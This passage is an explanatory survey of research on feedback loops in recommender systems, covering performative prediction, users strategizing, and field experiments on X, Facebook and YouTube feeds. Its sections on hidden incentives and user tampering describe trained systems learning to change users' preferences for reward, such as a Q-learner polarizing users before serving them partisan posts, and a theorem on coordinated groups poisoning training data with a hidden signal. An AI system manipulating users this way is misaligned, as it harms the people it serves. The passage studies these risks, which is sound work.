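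Write *θ* for the model's settings. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution *D*. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use, so that releasing *θ* produces data from *D*(*θ*). Training minimizes a loss, which is a number that is lower when the model does better. There are then two things that "the best model" could mean:

- A **stable point** is a model that has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data gives back the same model.
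- An **optimal point** is a model whose loss, measured on the data that it produces, is lower than any other model's would be on the data that the other model would produce.

To see the difference, let *θ* be how strongly a feed pushes a topic. People's average interest in the topic is 1 + 0.2*θ*, so pushing it makes them somewhat more interested. The loss is *θ*²/2 − *θ* × interest, which for any given level of interest is lowest when *θ* equals that interest.

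The feed starts with no push. Interest is 1, so the first training sets *θ* to 1. That raises interest to 1.2, so the second training sets *θ* to 1.2. The next two trainings set *θ* to 1.24 and 1.248, and it converges to 1.25, where interest is also 1.25 and retraining changes nothing.

A system that accounts for its own influence would put 1 + 0.2*θ* into the loss before minimizing it. The loss becomes 0.3*θ*² − *θ*, which is lowest at *θ* = 1.67.

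| Push | Interest that results | Loss after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1, matching people's interest before any push | 1.20 | −0.70 |
| 1.25, the stable point | 1.25 | −0.78 |
| 1.67, the optimal point | 1.33 | −0.83 |

Suppose the designers wanted the push to match people's interest before the feed influenced it, which was 1. Retraining quickly converges to a push 25% stronger than that. The system that accounts for its own influence overshoots by 67%, yet has the lowest loss in the table. Convergence shows only that the model fits conditions it helped create, and "optimal" means only that the model minimizes the loss, which doesn't include what the designers wanted.

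A team couldn't find this problem in the feed's logs, because at the stable point it can collect fresh data, retrain and find that its model is still the best one available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". The feed that was stuck on topic A is in a similar position because every new reaction confirms that A scores above 0.4.

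Ordinary retraining alone would also not move from 1.25 to 1.67, because that move raises the loss on the existing data from −0.78 to −0.69. The move helps only after the stronger push has raised people's interest, so a system must account for that later effect to benefit from changing its users.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

(sensitivity × smoothness) / strong convexity < 1.

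Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Smoothness limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change, so a larger number means a less smooth loss. Strong convexity measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, which determines how tightly the data constrain the best model. In the example, sensitivity is 0.2 and the other two are 1, so the ratio is 0.2. Each round of training reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was, from 1.25 to 0.25, then 0.05 and 0.01.

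At a ratio of 1 or more, retraining may never settle. Suppose pushing a topic bores people, so their interest in it is 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is how hard the feed pushes it. If the push starts at 0, training sets it to 1. Interest then falls to 0, and the next round of training sets the push back to 0. The push alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although it would stay at 0.5 if it started there.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that combining data from earlier rounds of retraining can let a wider range of problems converge. If the bored feed trains on its last two rounds in equal parts, the push goes 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625 and on towards 0.5. Reusing older data conflicts with Cursor's on-policy training, which relies on data from the current model.

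How often to release a model is another trade-off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing after every small update with collecting more data before each release. Frequent release works well when people respond weakly to the model. When they respond strongly, waiting takes more data but gets close to a stable point in fewer releases.

These theorems are a poor guide to whether any particular feed will settle. The neural networks behind most feeds don't have strongly convex losses, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that the guarantee no longer holds if any one assumption fails. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which would mean that users aren't affected by what the feed showed them last month. Researchers have relaxed both assumptions in special cases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one such result for generative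 models that train on their own output, where retraining converges if that output stays a small enough share of the training data. But using the formula on a live product requires an estimate of how strongly its users respond.

### People who know the system is learning

Users can also change the data on purpose. Someone may skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want many more like it, and the log then records that she dislikes the song.

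Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this with a music player they built. They analysed 657 participants, who each listened in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told the rest nothing. Separately, they told half the participants at the outset that they would get personal recommendations at the end. In fact the player chose every song in both sessions at random, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed.

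People who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who heard that listening time mattered rated 6.4. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each one. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to train the algorithm.

Participants may have done what the researchers mentioned just to be obliging, which probably explains some of the difference between the first two groups. It explains the effect of expecting recommendations less well, because people who expected them also made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause and rewind, which the instructions never mentioned. The evidence for an effect on listening time is weak. People who were told that listening time mattered didn't listen longer on average, and signs that they varied their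 listening more from song to song weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some used private browsing to keep a search out of their history, and some kept separate accounts for different moods. These self-reports may run high because the participants had just spent ten minutes thinking about an algorithm. The behaviour wasn't limited to younger people, as those over 35 also changed how they rated songs.

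Training on data the system itself produced makes it harder to revise the system's target. Suppose a company finds that likes predict satisfaction well and gives them more weight. If users notice, they start using likes to tell the system what to show them, and a like no longer means what it meant in the data that justified the change. Reweighting old logs to estimate how people would react to a different system also becomes less reliable.

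Creators have stronger reasons to adapt than listeners, since their income or influence may depend on the ranking. The Polish party, for example, made its Facebook posts more negative in response to a new score. Chaney and colleagues point out that Amazon and Netflix produce content based on data about their customers' behaviour, so a recommender can change which films are made as well as which ones people see.

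Even small groups can have an effect if they coordinate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem about a group that adds a hidden signal, such as a watermark, to its own posts and makes sure that those posts carry the label it wants the system to learn. If the group supplies a fraction *α* of the training data, and a fraction *ξ* of ordinary posts carry the signal by chance, the system learns the association with a success rate of at least

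1 − *ξ*(1 − *α*)/*α*.

If one post in a thousand comes from the group and only one ordinary post in 100,000 carries the signal, the group succeeds at least 99% of the time. The signal has to be rare among ordinary posts. If one in a thousand already carries it, the guaranteed success rate drops to 0.1%. The theorem assumes that the company trains the best possible predictor on whatever data it receives, so a company that filters out suspicious posts would be harder to fool.

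## When a system gains by changing what users want

A system can raise its score by changing users' tastes. If people come to want things that are easy to supply or predict, they will click more often, and training that rewards clicks will reward whatever caused the change.

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or chooses, whatever its cause. Any feed causes some shifts, because people grow to like or tire of what they see. Whether training rewards a system for causing these shifts depends largely on how many of the user's later reactions count towards its score.

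### One reaction or two

Mira plays 60% of the cookery videos her video app shows her and 40% of the videos about a celebrity feud. But after the app shows her one feud video, she gets curious and plays 90% of the feud videos that follow. Tonight the app will show her two videos.

| First video | Second video | Expected plays |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery | Cookery | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Cookery | Feud | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
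| Feud | Cookery | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Feud | Feud | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 |

An app scored on one reaction at a time shows cookery first, because cookery gets 0.6 plays and the feud gets 0.4, and then shows cookery again for the same reason. An app scored on total plays shows the feud twice, losing 0.2 plays on the first video but gaining 0.3 on the second. Engineers often count later reactions for less, and if the second play counts for less than two thirds of the first, cookery scores higher over the two videos. Over ten videos, with every play counted equally, the feud gets 8.5 plays and cookery gets 6.

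The score doesn't measure whether Mira is glad to have her new interest. If the second kind of video taught chess, which is dull until you know the rules, a system that produced the same numbers would be acting like a good teacher.

A system's horizon is the number of steps it is optimized over, and a system with a horizon of one step is called "myopic". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that lengthening the horizon can create or remove a reason to influence people. A longer horizon gives training time to discover slow forms of influence, and gives that influence time to raise the score. In the paper's example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him conspiracy material scores −100 the first time, because he hates it, and +100 every time after that. Over *h* steps the total is 100(*h*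 − 2), which beats leaving him alone once *h* is at least 3. The paper also proves a general result, which is roughly that if a system can permanently change a user, and the changed user yields a higher average score in the long run, then a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile.

Clickbait, by contrast, gets clicks now but reduces users' trust later, so a one-step system uses it, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

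Research on these incentives consists of proofs and simulations. It can show when a system would gain by changing what users want, but not how often real products have learned to do it.

### An incentive that surfaces when models compete

Keeping a system myopic is harder than it sounds. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes incentives that training reveals from those that stay hidden. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise its score. The incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Mira's one-step app has a hidden incentive to show the feud, because doing so would raise total plays but its training compares only immediate reactions.

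To find out what leads programs to act on hidden incentives, Krueger and colleagues had them play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. In each round a program either defects or cooperates, which costs it half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round's score should therefore always defect, earning −0.5 a round, even though always cooperating would earn 0. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always defected.

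The researchers then added an outer process called population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The scoring rule stayed the same, but in large populations the programs now often cooperated. Programs that happened to cooperate did better in later rounds, so the selection kept them.

This happened even when selection followed every round. A program that is cooperating now was probably cooperating in the previous round, so it is already collecting the benefit and looks better than its rivals. A similar correlation misled Q-learning, a standard training method, even without an outer process. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

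A company has an outer process of this kind if it trains several models on immediate clicks and keeps whichever one brings the most users back after a month. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that repeated retraining and tuning might in this way push even short-term systems towards manipulative long-term strategies. This could happen without anyone planning it. The pressure would probably be much weaker than in the experiments, though, because failures there became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection, and a company might compare only two versions a month.

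Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Each program moves to a different copy of the game after every round, so the point it earns by cooperating goes to the next program to arrive. Swapping cut cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, except in some small populations with frequent selection, where it still reached 20%.

Context swapping did not work well in the simulated news recommender, which is closer to the case that matters. In that simulation, seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users visit more or less often depending on how well the top article suits them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Within a few hundred steps, only one type of user was typically left.

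Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, it caused less, so a safety test on a weak model could have missed the problem. Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into their simulated users and found that selection can amplify such shifts where they exist.

### Polarize first, satisfy later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. In the paper's causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's interests, which affect later clicks, which bring reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if a system can raise its expected reward through this chain. They call it "exploited" if the trained system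 makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect users' interests.

The simulation shows each user 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing posts from the opposite side makes users more partisan and increases the share of their own side's posts that they click on, up to a maximum of 75%.

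Q-learning found a three-stage strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to infer the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the side the user disliked, though these got few clicks. For the rest of the session it showed posts from the user's own side, which the user, now more polarized, clicked more often. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including partisans who had not been part of its training. It showed centrist posts to centrists, whom the posts could not polarize.

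A crude alternative earned similar rewards by picking sources at random for ten posts and then staying with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the harmful strategy even though a milder one was available. It could also mean that a company could give up the harmful strategy without losing much reward. But about three of the ten random posts come from the opposite side, so some of the alternative's clicks may also come from polarization.

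The simulation is small, and its rule that opposing views polarize people simplifies findings from social media research. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy. The neural-network versions used in industry have no such guarantee and might never find that strategy.

One possible fix is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's interests predicts, instead of her actual clicks. The system then gains nothing by changing her interests. But if she takes up politics on her own, the feed will keep matching her old interests. A better fix would have to distinguish changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

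### Staying close to a "safe" change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences and judge whether those changes are acceptable. They first train a neural network on logs of the lists users saw and the items they picked, to infer users' preferences and how these change. They then run simulated users through a new recommender before its release to estimate how it would shift their preferences. Finally, they compare the predicted shifts with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust.

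Let *r*(*u*) be the engagement that the chosen items would get from someone with preferences *u*. The distance between the actual path and a safe one is

*r*(*u*, actual) − *r*(*u*, safe),

averaged over possible outcomes and added up over time. It is large when the items suit the person whom the system has produced but would not have suited the person she would otherwise have been. Penalizing the distance from two safe paths gives a training score of the form

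*r*(*u*, now) + *a* × *r*(*u*, at the start) + *b* × *r*(*u*, under random recommendations).

The weights *a* and *b* set the strength of the penalty, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. To score well, an item has to please the user as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would be after a period of random recommendations.

If a user's starting preferences are taken as safe, every change is suspect, including the changes that come with growing up. Using the random recommender to stand in for no recommender assumes that random content doesn't affect how people develop, but random picks from a catalogue full of gossip are mostly gossip. Carroll and colleagues (2023) also ask what "no recommender" should mean, since a user without this feed might have a chronological one, a competitor's or none. And if people would have become more polarized without a recommender,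 this baseline counts that polarization as safe.

The table gives the average total engagement in their simulation when the system had access to the simulated users' true behaviour.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
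| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system earned the most engagement by choosing items with slightly negative value under users' initial preferences. With the penalty, the chosen items had positive value under those preferences, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though few companies would consider a 30% drop small.

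Some of the improvement follows from the design, because training rewarded the penalized systems for doing well in the last two columns. The researchers had also made users with certain preferences more predictable, to give a long-horizon system a reason to push people toward those preferences. A harder test replaced users' true behaviour with the learned model of users. The model still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, so a company relying on it would have identified the worse system. But the company would have badly underestimated how bad that system was. When both systems had also been trained on simulated users, the model estimated the unpenalized system's total over the three measures at 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36.

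### Myopic systems change tastes too

Even the myopic system without a penalty moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less far. Giving people what they like today can change them as a side effect, even when the system's objective doesn't reward changing them.

The model by Dean and Morgenstern, in which repeating a mildly liked item leads to near-perfect ratings, shows how fast this can happen. They represent a person's taste and an item as arrows of length 1, and the rating as how closely the arrows align, from −1 to 1. After each showing,

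new taste = old taste + *η* × rating × item,

rescaled to length 1, where *η* is the person's sensitivity. If *η* is 0.1 and the app keeps showing an item that starts with a rating of only 0.1, the rating reaches 0.74 after 25 showings and more than 0.99 after 50. A company would see its ratings climb and conclude that it had understood the user.

If a system gives each person the item they rate highest, everyone's taste moves towards the nearest available item. The differences among people who share a nearest item disappear, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". This can happen without people splitting into two hostile camps.

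Their remedy is to mix recommendations randomly in calculated proportions. Someone halfway between jazz and folk becomes a jazz listener if she hears only jazz, but randomly alternating the two can keep her roughly where she began. This works if the catalogue has suitable items on different sides of her taste, if the system can work out where she started, and if she becomes less impressionable over time. Trying to keep her tastes fixed has the same weakness as the starting-preferences baseline, because it counts all change as failure. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, also use randomness in a model of a click-maximizing news service, and find that designers can reduce its influence on opinion by giving up some effectiveness.

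Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a model published in 2026 in which enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity, then falls as listeners get bored. A platform that judges music by a few weeks of engagement drops unfamiliar styles before listeners have learned to like them, and keeps playing favourites until listeners tire of them. Knight's example is early hip-hop, which would probably have failed an A/B test on disco fans in 1978.

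Looking further ahead would fix that mistake, but the model also includes a second one, treating engagement as a measure of fixed quality. When listeners tire of overplayed music, a platform that makes this mistake attributes their boredom to the music itself and moves on to the next favourite, which it then overplays too. Its predictions can become extremely accurate because they describe the cycles it causes, which resembles a stable point in performative prediction. Moderate prediction errors can then make listeners better off by resting overplayed music and giving unfamiliar music a chance, but large errors make them worse off.

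Salvador (2026) notes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that the model uses no data from Spotify's or Netflix's subscribers. Knight proposes testing the model by comparing algorithmic playlists with ones made by human curators, and expects the algorithmic ones to be narrower and to bore people faster. In an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that better recommendations moved viewing from a few hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles, which complicates the general worry about narrowing. That result describes all users' viewing combined, so individual tastes could still have narrowed.

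Knight's advice to lengthen the horizon conflicts with the case for keeping systems myopic. Both can be right, because a longer horizon helps when the harm eventually lowers the score, as boredom does when people stop listening, but makes things worse when changing the user raises the score, as it does with Bob.

### What makes influence manipulation

Few people would call every change in preferences manipulation. A program that orders maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe. Carroll and colleagues (2023) consider four criteria that might separate manipulation from acceptable influence: incentives, intent, concealment and harm. Each has problems as a definition.

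An incentive to manipulate users isn't enough to show that a system manipulates them, since it may never act on that incentive. Nor is an incentive necessary, because an untrained system that behaves at random could manipulate someone by chance. Requiring intent rules out such accidents. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they add that this doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Kasirzadeh and Evans's idea of exploited tampering comes close to a test, because it depends on what the system would have learned if its influence had no effect. Researchers can run that test in a simulation but not on a live product, where they can't stop users from changing.

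*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the aims of the designers or the product, or relying on foreseeable harm, as negligence law does. This approach suits retraining loops better than searching for a plan inside the model. The staff who choose the score a system optimizes may never intend to change anyone's tastes, but they can often foresee that it will happen.

Concealment is the most popular criterion for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The standard objection, made by Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, is that guilt trips are manipulative but often work on people who can see exactly what is going on. Carroll and colleagues reply that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion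 if she doesn't. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and a guilt trip usually leaves several, so the objection seems to stand. Concealment is also hard to judge for a feed, because most users know that an algorithm picks their posts but very few know what it maximizes.

The remaining issue is harm, and people disagree about whether manipulation always causes it. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by relying on people's inertia. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others say that bypassing people's judgement harms them anyway. One proposed definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Applying that definition to a feed again requires deciding what "without it" means.

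### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that analysing causes cannot settle whether a recommender is manipulating people's preferences, because people welcome some of the changes it causes. The answer depends on their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that kept all his tastes fixed would prevent a change he wants.

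People also care how a change comes about. Ashton and Franklin therefore want systems to ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. This assumes that the system can predict the change, which it did only roughly in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which Facebook would ask people how much time they would want to spend on it next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Companies that earn money from the time people spend on their products have an obvious reason not to ask these questions.

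Meta-preferences are probably steadier than passing tastes, but they can change too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change them first and then have the user's approval for its other changes. Asking users for approval only after their preferences have changed is even less safe, because the system has already shaped their answers.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows that this problem would remain even if designers knew users' preferences perfectly at every moment. In its example, Bob at first wants the system never to show him conspiracy material, but after his preferences change, he wants it always to do so. No policy is best by both standards. The paper compares eight rules for choosing which preferences count, and finds that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much.

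The system gains by converting Bob if each moment is judged by the preferences he has at the time. It gains even more if everything is judged by his final preferences, because his initial objection no longer counts. Using his initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, it rewards the system for keeping him one. Retraining on his latest preferences may not free him from this, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

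Optimizing for a user's initial preferences can lead to a result the user doesn't enjoy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

Two examples with the same mathematics can lead to different verdicts, as the celebrity feud and chess examples did. Designers therefore can't derive the right rule from the mathematics, and have to make a moral judgement about the particular change in what users want.

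The most cautious of the eight rules allows a policy only if every version of the person who could result would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. A tutor could still teach under this rule, as long as the pupil would approve both before and after. In Bob's case, the rule permits only leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has nothing useful to do under this rule, its designers should reconsider whether to build it.

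## Field experiments on whether feeds change people

In a simulation, the programmer chooses how users' tastes change, so testing whether feeds change people requires experiments on real users. Researchers have run several, mostly about politics.

The worry about feeds that retrain on reactions combines three claims:

- The feed affects people, so its users end up with different opinions or habits than they would otherwise have had.
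- Retraining strengthens the effect, so later versions of the feed change people more than earlier ones did.
- The system has learned to change people because that pays. In other words, training favoured certain posts because they altered users in ways that later raised the score.

Almost all the published experiments test only whether a feed affects people, by randomly assigning them to different feeds. An effect found this way may not come from retraining, because a feed that never retrained could also change people's opinions, as a newspaper can. To measure what retraining adds, researchers would have to compare older and newer versions of the system. Even if retraining strengthens the effect, the change in opinion may not raise the score the system optimizes. Finding out whether it does would require knowing why the system selected the posts it did.

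### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 X let users choose between two tabs. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. "For you" reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Because anyone could switch tabs, the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each one to a tab, and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

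Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to keep theirs. This measured the effect of turning the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
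|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events, combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 (about −0.03 to 0.06) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (about −0.04 to 0.03) | 0.00 (about −0.02 to 0.03) |

The intervals marked "about" follow from the published P values. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

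Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. For example, 25% of those who switched called the Trump investigations unacceptable in every way the survey asked about, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues chose that example for display, so the combined index, which uses every question, is a safer guide. The interval for the effect on that index runs from a change few people would notice to nearly twice the central estimate. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, but the sample was too small to be sure.

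Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views. A lack of data doesn't explain this, because the group was three times as large and its interval rules out a reversal of 0.12.

### Why the effect might outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that each of several hundred participants would have seen in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organizations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological feed, and liberal posts made up 33% and 32%.

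People who switched to the algorithm then began following more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological tab. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm than for people who had never switched. Returning to the chronological setting would therefore not have restored their old feed. This comparison includes only people who ran the extension at the end, and only 599 participants in the whole study did.

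People who had used the algorithm for years and then switched it off kept following the same accounts. If those accounts were what had influenced them, switching off the algorithm would leave that influence in place.

The weak point is that nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect persists by comparing two groups who had chosen different settings beforehand. Chronological users were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in temperament, such as wanting more control over what they read. A direct test would give chronological users the algorithm for seven weeks, take it away and survey them again some months later.

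### Reading null results from Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the main evidence came from the 2020 American election, when academics and Meta researchers altered the feeds of consenting users for three months. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes one experiment in which some people saw the newest posts first on Facebook or Instagram. On Facebook, this increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from a base of 2.6% of the feed, and cut uncivil content by 43%. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or other key attitudes.

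Finding no change in political attitudes after switching off the algorithm doesn't rule out that it affects them. The participants had been using algorithmic feeds before the study began, and a chronological feed is still made of the friends, pages and groups they had already chosen. Suppose an algorithm shifts a new user's opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in the first two months, mostly through the accounts she starts to follow, and has no further effect. An experiment that switches it off five years later will find nothing, even though she would have held different opinions without it. On X, the effect of switching the algorithm off turned out to be a poor guide to the effect of switching it on.

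This doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone. Nobody has published a comparable switch-on experiment on Facebook, and the two platforms differ in other ways that could explain the results. About half the posts in the X study were political, compared with 13.5% of the content in the Facebook participants' feeds. The two studies used different classifiers, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

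The Meta experiments were also less decisive than their size suggests. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023) compares the findings with predictions that Dean Eckles, a former Facebook researcher, wrote down before seeing them. He had predicted effects on survey answers of 0.02 standard deviations or less. The experiments' standard errors were 0.01 or more, so they would often have missed effects of that size. When the researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds, for example, the interval for affective polarization ran from −0.005 to 0.030. An effect of 0.02 every three months would add up to 0.4 over five years if it accumulated in full. The experiments give no reason to expect that, but they can't rule it out.

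Eckles did find one significant effect of the chronological feed, which reduced participants' knowledge of the news by 0.035 standard deviations (0.008 to 0.061). The change wasn't significant when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble American users as a whole, which made the estimates less precise.

A separate experiment tested whether feeds polarize people by surrounding them with those who agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. This is good evidence against a large benefit from that change over three months. As in the chronological-feed experiment, participants had already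 been using the ranked feed before the study began.

These experiments also changed the feed for one person at a time. Iyer (2023) points out in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that participants' friends still had the ranked feed, which could influence what those friends shared. Milli and colleagues add that ranking may affect the posts people write, and someone switched to a chronological feed still reads those posts. Iyer also reports that participants with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so they partly replaced one algorithm with others.

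Having people leave the platform removes both the algorithm and the accounts they follow. For another part of the 2020 project, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and had a random subset deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the study's preset threshold. They consider this consistent with their account of what happened on X, but it is weak support because people who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends and groups and stop seeing its advertisements.

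### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site, which gave them more control over what people saw. The site showed real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments.

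In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four options. Some people got balanced sets, with two options from the same political side as the last video and two from the other. Others got slanted sets, with three from the same side and one from the other. Sessions averaged about 23 minutes, and the researchers surveyed people a week before and immediately after.

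The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), only two effects were significant, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the data rule out a shift of more than about 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving one step on every question.

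The three-to-one treatment was milder than it sounds because the slant depended on the last video, so one choice from the other side reversed it. Someone who picked at random after a liberal opening video would have a 75% chance of choosing a liberal video next, then about 63%, 56% and 53%. That averages 62%, compared with 50% under balanced recommendations. In practice, the slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. With four choices each, that is about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives.

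The fourth experiment, a stronger test, assigned 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, with some sequences becoming steadily more extreme. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates' views did shift modestly depending on whether they saw a liberal or conservative sequence, so the videos could persuade people and the survey could detect it.

Half an hour is still very little time on YouTube, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their site also didn't adapt to anyone's viewing history or retrain on what people chose. The experiments therefore test whether a given set of recommendations affects people in the short term, and can't show whether a system that keeps learning would affect them more. In a longer field study that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers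 nudged more than 2,000 regular YouTube users towards balanced news. This changed what the users watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Bots that take over from real viewers

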